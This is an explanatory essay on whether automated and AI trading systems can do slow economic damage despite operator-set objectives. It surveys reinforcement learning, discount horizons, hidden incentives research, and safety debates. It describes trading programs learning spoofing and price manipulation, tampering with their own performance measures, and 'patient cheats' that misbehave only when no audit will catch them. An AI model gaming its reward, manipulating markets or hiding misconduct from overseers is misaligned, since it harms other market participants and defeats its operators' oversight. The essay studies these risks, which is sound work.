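# Whether automated trading systems can cause long-horizon economic damage, or whether human-set objectives bound them

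## What automated traders are told to do, and what slow economic damage is

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), European law defines it as any trading in which an algorithm determines some parameter of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The definition excludes only programs that pass an order on to an exchange or process the trade afterwards.

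Electronic order books replaced the trading floor, and high-frequency firms then began to compete over microseconds. According to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, trading programs used to carry out people's decisions but increasingly make the decisions themselves, first through trial-and-error learning and now with language models.

Every automated trading program has an operator, the firm or person that deploys it and sets its objective and limits. The objective is the quantity the program has to maximise, such as profit adjusted for risk. The policy is the rule that turns what the program observes into orders, and either a person writes it or the program learns it. People often confuse the question of whether a program can develop goals beyond its operator's objective with the separate question of whether it can do lasting economic damage without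 such goals.

### The kinds of trader and what people still decide

The simplest automated traders execute orders that somebody else has decided on. A pension fund that wants a million shares cannot buy them at once without driving up the price, so a program splits the order into small pieces and releases them over the day. A common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, the day's average price with each trade counted in proportion to its size. If a tenth of the day's trading usually falls in the first half-hour, the program buys about 100,000 shares then. People choose the stock, the quantity, the deadline and the benchmark. The US securities regulator (SEC, 2014) treated these programs separately from high-frequency trading in its review of the research, because the investors behind them typically hold positions for far longer than a day.

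A market maker offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Its quotes give the market liquidity, which means others can trade more easily without moving the price. Its main risk is trading with better-informed customers who buy just before the price rises, and the spread has to cover those losses. The operator of an automated market maker chooses which instruments it trades, how much capital is at stake and the largest position it may hold. *AI in Trading* (2026), a report from the industry-led Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), describes four steps behind an illustrative currency dealer's quotes. First, language models turn news and analysts' reports into signals. Statistical models then forecast prices and compare the dealer's positions with the risk it is willing to take. Next, pricing and execution algorithms, some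 of which learn by trial and error, propose quotes and trades. Finally, automated checks stop any trade that would breach limits on position, size or price.

Statistical strategies also make the investment decision. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published in 2023 by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, gives a minimal example of a program that sends a buy order whenever it predicts that the price will be higher in one second. The prediction may come from a trader's rule of thumb, such as that a share which has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising, or from a regression on a thousand market variables. In both cases, a programmer specified what the program does with the prediction.

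With reinforcement learning, the programmer doesn't write that last part. The program tries actions, receives a reward after each, and learns to repeat those followed by higher rewards. In the AFM's example, a market maker can bid at any of a hundred price levels. For a given state of the order book, bidding at the fifth-best level contributed most to profitable runs in training, so the program bids there in that state. The programmer supplied the list of levels but could not have known which one the program would pick.

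Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), explains the common form known as Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of market situation s and action a: its estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action in that situation. After each step it moves the estimate towards what has just happened. In the standard version:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next situation)

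Here α is the weight on new experience, and γ is the discount factor, discussed further below in connection with horizon. Another setting controls how often the program tries something other than its current best action, and this rate usually falls as its estimates improve. People still choose the reward, the list of actions, what the program can observe, these settings, and the real or simulated market in which it trains.

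The newest automated traders run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. CNA's 2026 commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* is an account by a hydrologist who had never traded but had such a system ready within a week. The hydrologist described the system in plain language to a coding tool, reviewed the code and directed revisions. The system reads news and social media, estimates the odds of events, sizes its own bets and trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. Large firms are more cautious. In February 2026, FMSB understood that no generative models were trading directly in wholesale markets. In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

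### From the owner's wish to the order

EU supervisors define a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. That objective is in the middle of a chain that begins with a saver who wants a secure retirement. The saver's fund has a mandate, perhaps to beat a share index without much more volatility. A trading desk turns the mandate into a number that a program can maximise, such as daily profit minus a penalty for risk. The program then places orders according to a policy derived from that number.

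The first gap is between what savers want and what the fund manager is told to do. Savers also benefit from markets in which trading is cheap and capital reaches productive firms, but a manager with a mandate to beat an index is not paid for either.

A mandate is hard to turn into an objective because the desk needs a figure it can compute every day or every minute, and anything the figure leaves out does not count. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) uses the term "specification gaming" for programs that score well on such a figure while missing its purpose. In the standard example, a learning program in a boat-racing game drove in circles instead of heading for the finish line, because circling let it collect bonus points repeatedly.

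A trading program can also learn a policy that serves its objective poorly. FMSB describes a learning trader that treats a price rise caused by its own purchases as a signal to buy, so it buys faster and pushes the price up further. Profit was the right measure here, but the program had learned a poor way to earn it.

Ordinary software faults can break the last link, from policy to order, as when Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Most of the hard limits also apply at this link: price collars and caps on order size, positions and losses. These limits check each order and the resulting position. A harmful pattern of small, correctly priced orders could pass them, which is why FMSB also wants separate monitoring for prohibited patterns of behaviour.

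### Written instructions, unforeseen strategies and goals of its own

An execution program that splits an order according to a fixed schedule follows written instructions. If it causes harm, the fault lies in the instructions or in the decision to run them, and an engineer can find the responsible line of code.

A learning trader may instead serve its objective in a way that nobody foresaw. The usual example is spoofing, in which a trader that wants to sell first places large buy orders it will later cancel. Others see the apparent demand, the price rises, and the trader sells at the better price. The AFM points out that a program can arrive at this without any intent to mislead, because it learns only that the sequence improves its results. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* had already concluded that there was no reason to assume in advance that a profit-maximising learner would miss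 such tricks, provided that other traders could be fooled by them. Similar behaviour occurs outside finance. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) treats it as established that reinforcement learners often maximise their reward in ways their designers did not foresee.

An automated trader has a goal of its own if its behaviour is guided by an aim that departs from the objective its operator set. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, says trading agents' objectives might "drift from original goals", but gives no example from a market. The AFM adds a mechanism that could apply to language models, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Further training on a narrow task can produce bad behaviour well outside that task, and the effect appears stronger in more capable models.

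Spoofing for profit is therefore not evidence that a program has a goal of its own, even if the spoofing would surprise the operator. Fining the program for every cancelled order and letting it retrain would help to distinguish the two. If only profit sustained the spoofing, it should fade. A program with its own aim would give up reward to keep pursuing it, switching methods if the old ones stopped working. Persistence alone is weak evidence of such an aim, because a program that has stopped learning will repeat an old habit whatever it now earns.

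### How far ahead a trader looks

A trader's horizon is how far into the future the consequences of an action count towards its objective. In reinforcement learning the discount factor γ sets it. The program maximises

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

When the discount factor γ is below 1, rewards count for less the later they arrive. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of the horizon. A γ of 0.95 gives 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 periods.

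How long that is depends on the length of a period, so the discount factor alone isn't enough to tell whether a trader is short-sighted. If the program acts once a minute, 20 periods are 20 minutes, and a $1 million loss one US trading day (390 minutes) later counts as about a fifth of a cent. If a period is a quarter of a year, the same factor gives a horizon of five years, and a $1 million loss a year away counts as about $815,000. A program that trades every minute would need a factor of roughly 0.99999 to have a horizon of one trading year.

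Some methods do not discount future rewards. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studies price-setting programs that maximise their average reward per period, so a distant period counts as much as the next one.

A trading program that looks only 20 minutes ahead can still have lasting effects, because it can run for years and repeat the same costly behaviour every day. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) finds that independent learning algorithms that optimise only for immediate profit can still settle into collusive outcomes, through statistical links between their learning processes.

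### Damage that builds up over months or years

Slow damage is economic harm, intended or not, that accumulates over months or years. It can reach the wider economy through four channels.

Trading can become more expensive. The AFM expects wider spreads where learning traders fall into tacit collusion, meaning they all profit by competing less, without agreeing to do so or communicating. It also describes programs that recognise a large institution's buying pattern and buy ahead of it. Institutions may respond by moving their orders to less visible venues, which leaves fewer orders in the public market for everyone else to trade against. An extra annual cost of 0.05% of a fund's value looks small in any one year, but it reduces the final amount by about 1.5% after thirty years.

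Prices can become less informative, meaning that they reflect less closely what assets are worth. If informed traders trade less aggressively to protect their joint profits, less of what they know gets into prices. Goldstein links weaker competition to losses in both liquidity and informativeness. Companies then raise money at the wrong price, and some capital goes to the wrong companies.

A third channel combines leverage, which is trading with borrowed money, and crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions or react alike. Suppose firms let their positions grow as measured volatility falls, so that half the volatility permits twice the position. Their positions then grow large during a long calm without anyone breaking a limit. If the firms also use similar models and data, as the AFM fears, one shock can make them all sell together, and positions built up over years may be sold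 within minutes.

Finally, people can lose their understanding of the market. A self-learning system may drift as its data change, even if its code stays the same, and the AFM warns that the audit trail can become less complete or disappear. FMSB accepts that there are practical limits to explaining complex models and recommends monitoring their outputs instead. This works well for a price forecast, which anyone can compare with the price that followed, but less well for a spread, because nobody observes the spread that stronger competition would have produced.

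A crash is easier to see than slow damage because it has a date and a visible price path, and investigators can look for a trigger. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In April 2025, a false post about a pause in tariffs swung the S&P 500 index from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, before the White House denied the story. Slow damage can be detected only by comparing the market with an estimate of how it would otherwise have behaved.

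### What human-set objectives can guarantee

After Knight Capital's losses, Lawrence Pingree, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "Computers do what they're told" and warned that computers told to do the wrong thing will do it very well (quoted in Davey, 2017, *The Financial World of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute). Goldstein holds that learning traders are "not following instructions of the humans who deploy them" and find their own strategies. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a learning trader has an objective even though it has no instructions about which orders to place. Its unforeseen strategy may serve that objective exactly.

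The bounded view is that human-set objectives, limits and competition keep automated traders from doing serious slow damage. Much of the case for this view comes from FMSB, which reports that AI is currently mostly a component of a larger system, that people supervise that system and can intervene, and that the hard limits lie outside the AI, where the model cannot alter them. FMSB drew these observations from its own members, who know the systems well but also have an interest in keeping the present rules. It limits its assurance to current practice and acknowledges that full autonomy, or AI inside the control layer, would change the assessment.

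Competition is a second safeguard, since a market maker that charges too much should lose business to a cheaper rival. Aldridge cites early evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, and a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, barred only from loss-making trades, were nearly as efficient as human traders. This suggests that efficiency depends mostly on the market's rules and little on the quality of individual traders. However, Aldridge notes that the argument assumes traders' errors are independent, and programs trained on similar data may make the same errors at the same time.

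The opposite view is that the objective gives little protection, because pursuing profit can itself cause the harm. Goldstein argues that testing each program in isolation is not enough because each one learns in a market made up of the others. Supervision may also weaken as programs become more autonomous. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, though she finds that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

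The sharpest disagreement is about collusion. FMSB regards the risk from learning traders as the same in principle as the risk from two human traders, or from two firms running conventional automated strategies. Goldstein thinks the comparison fails because learning programs in his simulations held back from competing without communication or intent. People find that hard to do, which is why regulators have looked for one or the other.

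## Theory: whether a short-term goal keeps a trader short-sighted

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy published an online post that named algorithmic trading as a central example of the risk from advanced AI. The popular example at the time was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Kosoy wanted a more realistic example, partly because policymakers might one day need one. Kosoy picked trading as an application that was especially prone to failure and in which firms were likely to use the most advanced AI.

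*Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) gives several reasons for people worried about AI to study finance. The sector is critical to the economy. It may also be fragile, because it runs on information and beliefs and its parts depend on each other in complicated ways. AI was already common in trading and credit decisions, and firms kept their methods secret. A profit objective also has no natural stopping point. A firm that makes $1 million a day would rather make $2 million, so it always has a reason to want a more capable system.

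### Objections to the example

One commenter on Kosoy's post doubted that trading would attract the most capable AI, because the largest profits come from founding a company around a product that changes the world. A trading program can only place orders, so it cannot do that, at least until it models the world well enough to use the effect of its orders on share prices to carry out a plan. This limit is weaker for an agent built on a language model, which may also be able to send messages or use a web browser.

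The same commenter thought heavy models were too slow for high-frequency trading. Someone replied that a slow model can run in the background, adjusting the settings of a fast program and eventually designing the program itself. The currency dealer in FMSB's illustration divides the work similarly, using language models to read the news and other algorithms to set the quotes.

The last objection was that slower trading means competing with human traders, who are among the best forecasters. People with private information do have an advantage over a program that learns only from prices, because prices reflect what average traders know. They can also trade less aggressively if they expect a program to read their orders. But people may not keep their advantage in forecasting, even if they have better information.

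Another commenter suggested that an economic system can be harmful without being intelligent. Bitcoin follows simple rules that pay people for computing power, and those people supply the intelligence. The payments led firms to design special chips and use large amounts of electricity.

In a later exchange under an issue of Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, two participants debated whether a trading system could transform the world. One saw no way for it to have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. That would require both a nearly omniscient machine and researchers who misjudged it so badly that they thought the possible losses were bounded, and the participant thought both unlikely. The other replied that if a trading company led the world in AI, continuing its research without regard to safety might look profitable right up until a catastrophe. That possibility means the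 firm's own finances can't be relied on to stop a catastrophe in time, though it doesn't make one more likely.

Slow damage requires far less capability than that. A trader can cause it by repeating a harmful habit or by preparing now for profits that come much later. A short horizon is supposed to prevent such preparation. This safeguard appeals to those who think human-set objectives limit the damage, because operators can set the horizon themselves.

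### A trader graded on one day's profit

Suppose an operator grades a trading program only on each day's profit and starts a fresh copy every morning. Researchers call such a program myopic, meaning that only the current period counts, as with a discount factor of 0.

In an online debate about this design, one side argued that it would not keep the trader short-sighted. The operator wants the bank balance to keep growing and will deploy a new copy each day. Each copy earns more if the previous one set up a profitable trade for it. Over a hundred days, a program that acts as if ten days' profit counted would therefore earn more per day on average than one that acts as if only one day's profit counted. Training on one-day profit would then favour the program with the longer horizon.

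The other side replied that today's copy doesn't improve its own grade by helping tomorrow's copy. Tomorrow's copy can use the benefit and prepare nothing for the next one. Today's copy will have shut down by then and can't take the benefit back, so it can't enforce a bargain. The first side answered that a copy would prepare without a bargain, simply because training had selected a policy that prepares.

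A small example shows that the answer depends on how the operator trains the program. A greedy policy earns 1.0 a day. A preparing policy gives up 0.3 today to add 0.5 tomorrow. In a market, this could mean quoting unusually good prices today so that customers come back, or it could mean starting a price rise for tomorrow's copy to sell into. The profit on any one day is

profit = 1.0 + 0.5 × (prepared yesterday) − 0.3 × (prepares today)

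where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not.

| | Does not prepare today | Prepares today |
|---|---|---|
| Did not prepare yesterday | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Prepared yesterday | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A policy that prepares every day earns 1.2 a day, compared with 1.0 for the greedy policy. Yet on any single day the program earns 0.3 more by skipping the preparation, whatever it did the day before. It earns the most in a day, 1.5, when it uses yesterday's preparation and doesn't prepare for tomorrow.

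Suppose the operator runs each policy for 100 days and keeps the one with the higher average daily profit. The greedy policy makes 100 in total. The preparing policy makes 0.7 on the first day and 1.2 on each of the other 99, which comes to 119.5. The operator keeps the preparing policy, even though the comparison uses only daily profits, because each policy trades in conditions it has created and the preparing policy's average includes the resulting benefit.

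If training credits each action only with that day's profit, it compares the two actions within the same row of the table. Not preparing earns 0.3 more in both rows, so the program learns to stop preparing, and profit settles at 1.0 a day. The operator has a short-sighted trader but earns 0.2 a day less than a competitor that allows preparation. People in the debate had noticed that deploying a different program each day would stop the copies from helping each other, but that the firm would lose the gains from coordination.

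With a daily discount factor of γ, preparing raises the program's discounted total if 0.5γ is greater than 0.3, that is, if γ is above 0.6. An operator can set γ to 0 in the program and still select for preparation by comparing policies over 100 days.

Crediting each day alone can also fail if the program has no record of what it did yesterday. It can then only compare its average profit on days when it prepared with its average on days when it didn't. Suppose it repeats the previous day's choice nine times out of ten. Days with preparation average 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.15, while days without it average 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05. Preparing looks better, although it always lowers the same day's profit. With these numbers, the error appears once the program repeats itself more than 80% of the time.

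The debaters also tried to write down an objective that would reliably keep a trader short-sighted. It takes the profit of a policy in the market that the policy has shaped by trading there forever, and subtracts the most that any policy could earn in one day in that same market:

score = own profit − highest possible one-day profit in the same market

In the example above, this score is higher for the greedy policy (1.0 − 1.0 = 0) than for the preparing policy (1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3). One participant had expected it to be higher for a policy with a long horizon, because a preparing trader does well in the market it has prepared.

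The other participant pointed out a loophole in the formula. A policy could set traps so that any trader that departs from it loses money. If skipping the preparation triggered a loss and left only 1.1 for the day, preparing would become the best one-day choice, and the preparing policy's score would rise to 0. Both participants thought this would be very hard to do with share trades alone. For example, a program could crash the market by selling its shares, but a trader who had bet on falling prices would profit. The formula also assumes that the market has settled around one policy, which rarely happens in real markets.

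### Experiments with learners that should have been short-sighted

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested several learning algorithms on a problem with the same structure. Auto-induced distributional shift means a change that a program causes in its own future inputs. They call the incentive to cause such a change hidden when a program could score higher by doing so but behaves as if that option did not exist. They examined whether changing the training method, but not the objective, could lead a program to act on the incentive.

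In the main test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 per round and always defecting averages −0.5, but defecting gives a higher reward in any single round. The discount factor is 0, meaning only the current round's reward counts, so the program should learn to defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

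They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Many of the learners now cooperated with their future selves. This happened more often with large populations, which are more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and with short intervals, which give selection more chances to spread them.

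The method graded each learner only on its reward in the last round of the interval. That was enough to favor cooperation, because a learner that had cooperated in the previous round started the last one with an advantage. In the trading example, an operator who looked only at the last day of each quarter would see a profit of 1.2 from the preparing policy and 1.0 from the greedy one.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested each separately. First, they replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised the summed reward of the last several rounds. Cooperation appeared again, but only if the sum covered more than one round, so a longer evaluation period can produce it. Second, they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer process. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It had made the error described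 above for a program without a record of yesterday. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so it associated cooperation with the good rounds that earlier cooperation had produced.

This second result matters for the bounded view because Q-learning is common in research on trading programs, and setting γ to 0 looks like a simple way to guarantee that a program stays short-sighted. The guarantee depends on whether the program observes everything its past actions have changed. A trading program can easily observe its own positions, but it may have no measure of how its past orders have changed other traders' behaviour.

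Another test in the paper used prediction instead of action. A program had to guess two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other stopped varying in the next round, which made it trivial to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removed the other number's entire variance in the next. Programs trained the ordinary way did not exploit this, but large populations under population-based training often did. Price forecasters can also affect what they forecast. The paper mentions the danger of a system raising an asset's value by publicly predicting that it will rise.

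To prevent the behaviour, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's preparation benefited whichever one came next. In the two simple tests, this reduced cooperation and its equivalent to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The exceptions were small populations with short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20% in one case. A trading firm could rotate its programs among markets in the same way. But prices in related markets influence one another, which violates the method's assumption that the copies are independent.

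Rotation failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service whose recommendations changed both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and by a larger amount. It caused more change than ordinary training only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, and caused less below that level. A test on a weak trading program could therefore give false reassurance about a stronger one.

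Trading firms use a form of population-based training when they run many variants of a strategy, close the worst and copy the best. If a firm reviews the variants each quarter, it favours those that profit from conditions they created earlier in the quarter, even if it trained every variant on one-day profit and nobody at the firm wanted a longer horizon.

The strength of the effect in a real market is uncertain. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made their two basic tests so simple that a learner would be sure to find the opportunity. A trader whose orders barely move the market can do little now to increase later profits. Daily profits are also noisy. If their standard deviation is 5, telling an average of 1.2 from an average of 1.0 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 5,000 days of trading by each policy, or roughly twenty years. A simulator can supply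 5,000 days quickly, but preparation will increase profits there only if the simulated market responds to the program's trades.

Many trading programs learn from recorded prices, which do not respond to the program's trades. Such a program cannot discover that moving the market now can increase its profits later. The paper describes training on past data as a common way to hide such incentives, but a brittle one if the people in charge don't know that the training is hiding them. An operator who later lets the program learn from live trading, perhaps just to keep it up to date, removes this protection without changing the objective.

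### Whether short-term systems can have long-term goals

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a broader case for short horizons in a 2022 essay about whether people could lose control of AI. They say a system has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its actions in retrospect. They count picking stocks today to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, and raising a company's value over the next decade as a long-term one. They class programs that execute trades as short-term systems.

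Barak and Edelman first argue that chaos limits the value of long-range planning. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, so an AI that plans over years would have little advantage over people who make their own long-term plans with the help of short-term AI.

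They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, though their decisions reach further ahead. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay. Chief executives also need experience and abilities that such tests measure poorly, and firms don't select them perfectly. If anything, their high pay suggests that ability matters a lot in the job.

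The chaos argument counts against slow damage that has to be planned, because a program can hardly plan a series of price movements ten years ahead when each movement depends on how thousands of other traders react. The argument has less force against harm that comes from repeating a profitable trade every day, which requires no long forecast.

Barak and Edelman also argue that programs are hard to train over long horizons. If a program receives its reward only after H steps and has a chance p of reaching a dead end at each step, its chance of getting a useful signal is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000 steps. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and write that such machines "cannot by design have any long-term goals".

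They give the example of an AI system that writes code and earns a reward whenever the code passes a set of tests. Once deployed, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on that task and score highly on everything afterwards. They think this worry is unfounded, because training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded the total over a series of tasks that the system had itself shaped. They point to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and trained to predict the next word. After a few bad predictions at the start, it could have made its own text very predictable by repeating one word forever, but it did not.

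In the trading example, their reasoning corresponds to training that scores each day separately. It is correct for a system that learned on tasks other people had set, such as human-written text or recorded prices. It no longer holds if a firm keeps the systems that score best over long runs in which they write their own tests or move the markets they trade in. In a footnote to the essay, they concede that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving a deliberately long-term system the right goals.

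The essay said in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that part of its premise is now out of date. In 2026, agents built on language models carry out long tasks with many steps, and even an amateur can leave one trading unattended. A program that runs for months doesn't necessarily plan that far ahead, since it may decide each bet separately. But an operator no longer has to teach a long horizon through delayed rewards, and can instead tell the agent in a sentence to make the account grow over the next year. Operators may have good reason to do this, because nobody can check each plan of a system that makes and executes its plans in milliseconds. Setting broader goals over longer periods is one way to keep some control.

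### How a learned goal could come to differ from the trained one

Christiano agreed that short, well-defined tasks would probably suit AI best. The disagreement was over whether training on such tasks would keep producing systems with only short-term goals. An operator can judge a system's decisions by reviewing them directly or by looking at their results. Judging by results often works better, but it also rewards a system for interfering with the measurement. For example, an AI programmer might write software that hides error reports. A trader graded on the closing value of its portfolio might buy a little more of a thinly traded share just before the close to raise the value of the shares it already holds in that company.

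If the firm discovers this a month later, it can label those trades as failures and retrain the system. According to Christiano, the system may then learn to leave the measurement alone, or it may learn to interfere only in ways that the firm will not catch later. In the second case, its behaviour depends on what happens a month or more ahead, although every task was short, because the firm has in effect lengthened the horizon by punishing interference it discovered late. Christiano compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern.

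The same thing could happen by selection alone. Suppose a firm has 100 variants of a trader, of which 90 cheat whenever it raises today's score, 5 never cheat, and 5 cheat only when no later audit would find out. An audit that removes the 90 leaves five honest traders and five patient cheats, and the firm cannot tell them apart from the audit's results. If patient cheating raises profits at all, the next round of selection by profit will favour it. How serious this is depends on how many patient variants exist at the start, which nobody in the discussion could measure. Christiano's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

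A critic in the discussion objected that firms would have to ignore a danger to themselves. A system that falsifies results costs its owner money, much as a dishonest employee does, and companies spend heavily to prevent that. Even a very capable system would also struggle to hide every trace. But the critic accepted that the argument would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on outsiders. This makes the objection weaker for markets than for most businesses. A trading system that inflates its reported profit harms its own firm, but if it earns real money by manipulating prices, it harms other people and the firm has less reason to look closely.

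*What failure looks like* describes a different route, in which training can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence and may come to dominate a system. This could plausibly happen at trading firms, because they give more capital to strategies that have done well. A tendency that happened to attract capital would grow, whether or not it served the firm's clients. The essay is about machine learning in general, so showing that such patterns form in trading systems would require evidence from those systems.

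A program can act on a long horizon without having a long-term goal of its own. The preparing trader gives up profit today, despite its one-day objective, because its operator selected it on results over 100 days. As with spoofing for profit, the habit should fade after retraining, in this case if the operator scores each day separately and lets the program see the previous day's preparation. A trader that waits to cheat until it expects not to be caught is harder to expose. An operator could put a trader in a simulated market where manipulation is profitable, make it appear that no audit will follow, and see whether its behaviour changes. The result would be informative only if the trader could not tell the simulation from the real market.

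## Theory: how a faithfully followed goal can still do slow damage

Even if training works perfectly and a trading program pursues only the profit its operator asked for, the program can do slow damage, because a profit figure leaves out most of what other people gain or lose. When the program buys ahead of a pension fund's orders, its objective includes the money it makes but not the higher price the fund then pays.

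### What happens to things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem, in which the world is described by a list of attributes that people value. A machine can change these attributes, but they compete for the same resources, so they can't all increase without limit. The machine's objective covers only some of the attributes. The machine changes the world step by step towards the highest score it can reach, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

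If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, even with no goal of its own.

The minimum may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't imply a disaster. The loss has no limit if two further conditions hold. The first is that, for any given standard of welfare, the feasible states that meet it form a closed and bounded set, so a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below the standard. Under some technical assumptions, this is true whenever each further unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The machine will bring welfare below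 any given level if that attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content, but a made-up market with two attributes works the same way. P is a trader's profit, and B is the benefit everyone else gets from the market. People value the total, P + B, but the trader maximises only P. P and B compete for resources, so e^P + e^B cannot exceed 2.

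| Trader's profit (P) | Benefit to everyone else (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

The total first rises as profit goes from −1 to 0, perhaps because a market maker that covers its costs provides a useful service. After that the total falls. Profit can never exceed 0.6931, the natural logarithm of 2, but the loss to everyone else grows without limit as profit approaches that ceiling. The last step in the table adds 0.003 to profit and about 3 to everyone else's loss. An operator who checked only the early results would have concluded that the objective was good.

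Real markets meet these conditions only in part. A firm can earn only so much by improving its service before further profit has to come from its customers, so trade-offs between its profit and other people's benefit do tend to turn bad. How much other people can lose is less clear. Investors who find a market too expensive can leave it, which caps what they lose through wide spreads. Losses of credit and jobs after a financial crisis can go much deeper, though they are still finite. The machine in the model also has complete control and unlimited time, while a trading firm has limited capital, rivals, and an operator who can change the objective. The model's unlimited loss therefore doesn't carry over to markets, but a profit-maximiser will still use up whatever its objective omits, as long as doing so is profitable.

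Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first requires the machine to leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. A trading system would have to make money without worsening the market for anyone else, and somebody would have to measure its effect on them. The second is to revise the objective regularly. This gives no guarantee if the machine can waste resources, because it could do great harm for a tiny gain in score before the first review. If it doesn't waste them, revision works as long as the objective always covers what people currently care about most and the machine makes only small changes between reviews.

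Slow damage easily meets the requirement that little changes between reviews. But reviewers also have to see what is happening to the omitted attributes, which is hard for a cost such as an uncompetitive spread.

### Track records that hide a risk

An objective can also be a misleading measure of what it is supposed to track. Suppose a strategy collects 1 a month, like a seller of crash insurance, and has a 1% chance each month of having to pay out 150. It loses an average of 0.5 a month (1 − 0.01 × 150), but it has about a 70% chance (0.99³⁶) of going three years without a payout and showing a profit throughout.

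The most common measure of profit adjusted for risk is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns

Suppose the strategy's results also fluctuate from month to month with a standard deviation of 1, and we ignore the safe return. Over three years without a payout, its monthly Sharpe ratio is about 1. The true ratio, which includes the rare payouts, is about −0.03. A strategy with no such payouts that earns 0.5 a month with a standard deviation of 2 has a ratio of 0.25, so it will usually rank far below the insurance seller.

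In 2007 the finance researchers William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch showed that managers can raise their Sharpe ratio without any skill or information. They can sell options, which bring in steady income but occasionally cause large losses, or take less risk after a lucky start and more after an unlucky one. The researchers proposed a replacement measure that penalises large losses more than in proportion to their size. It would rank option sellers poorly on a record long enough to include some of those losses, but it can't reflect losses that haven't happened yet.

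Performance fees give a manager a reason to choose such a strategy. Suppose the manager takes 20% of the profit in each profitable year and closes the strategy after the first payout. Over three years the manager can expect about 5.7 in fees, while the investors can expect to lose about 21. In 2010 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed how hard it is to design a fee that avoids this. A manager with no skill can make a fair bet that has a 1/1.1 (about 91%) chance of increasing a fund by 10% and otherwise loses everything. Repeating the bet each year gives a 62% chance of five straight years of 10% returns. Foster and Young concluded that penalties harsh enough to keep such managers out also drive away the skilled ones.

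A learning trader can end up with the same strategy without anyone trying to game a fee. If its training data cover three years without a payout, selling the insurance made money in every month of the data. A short horizon doesn't protect against this, because the loss is rare, not delayed. Even a program with a discount factor of 0 would learn to sell. Selection makes the problem worse, because if a firm starts 100 independent variants of the strategy, about 70 will have had no payouts after three years, and the firm will copy those.

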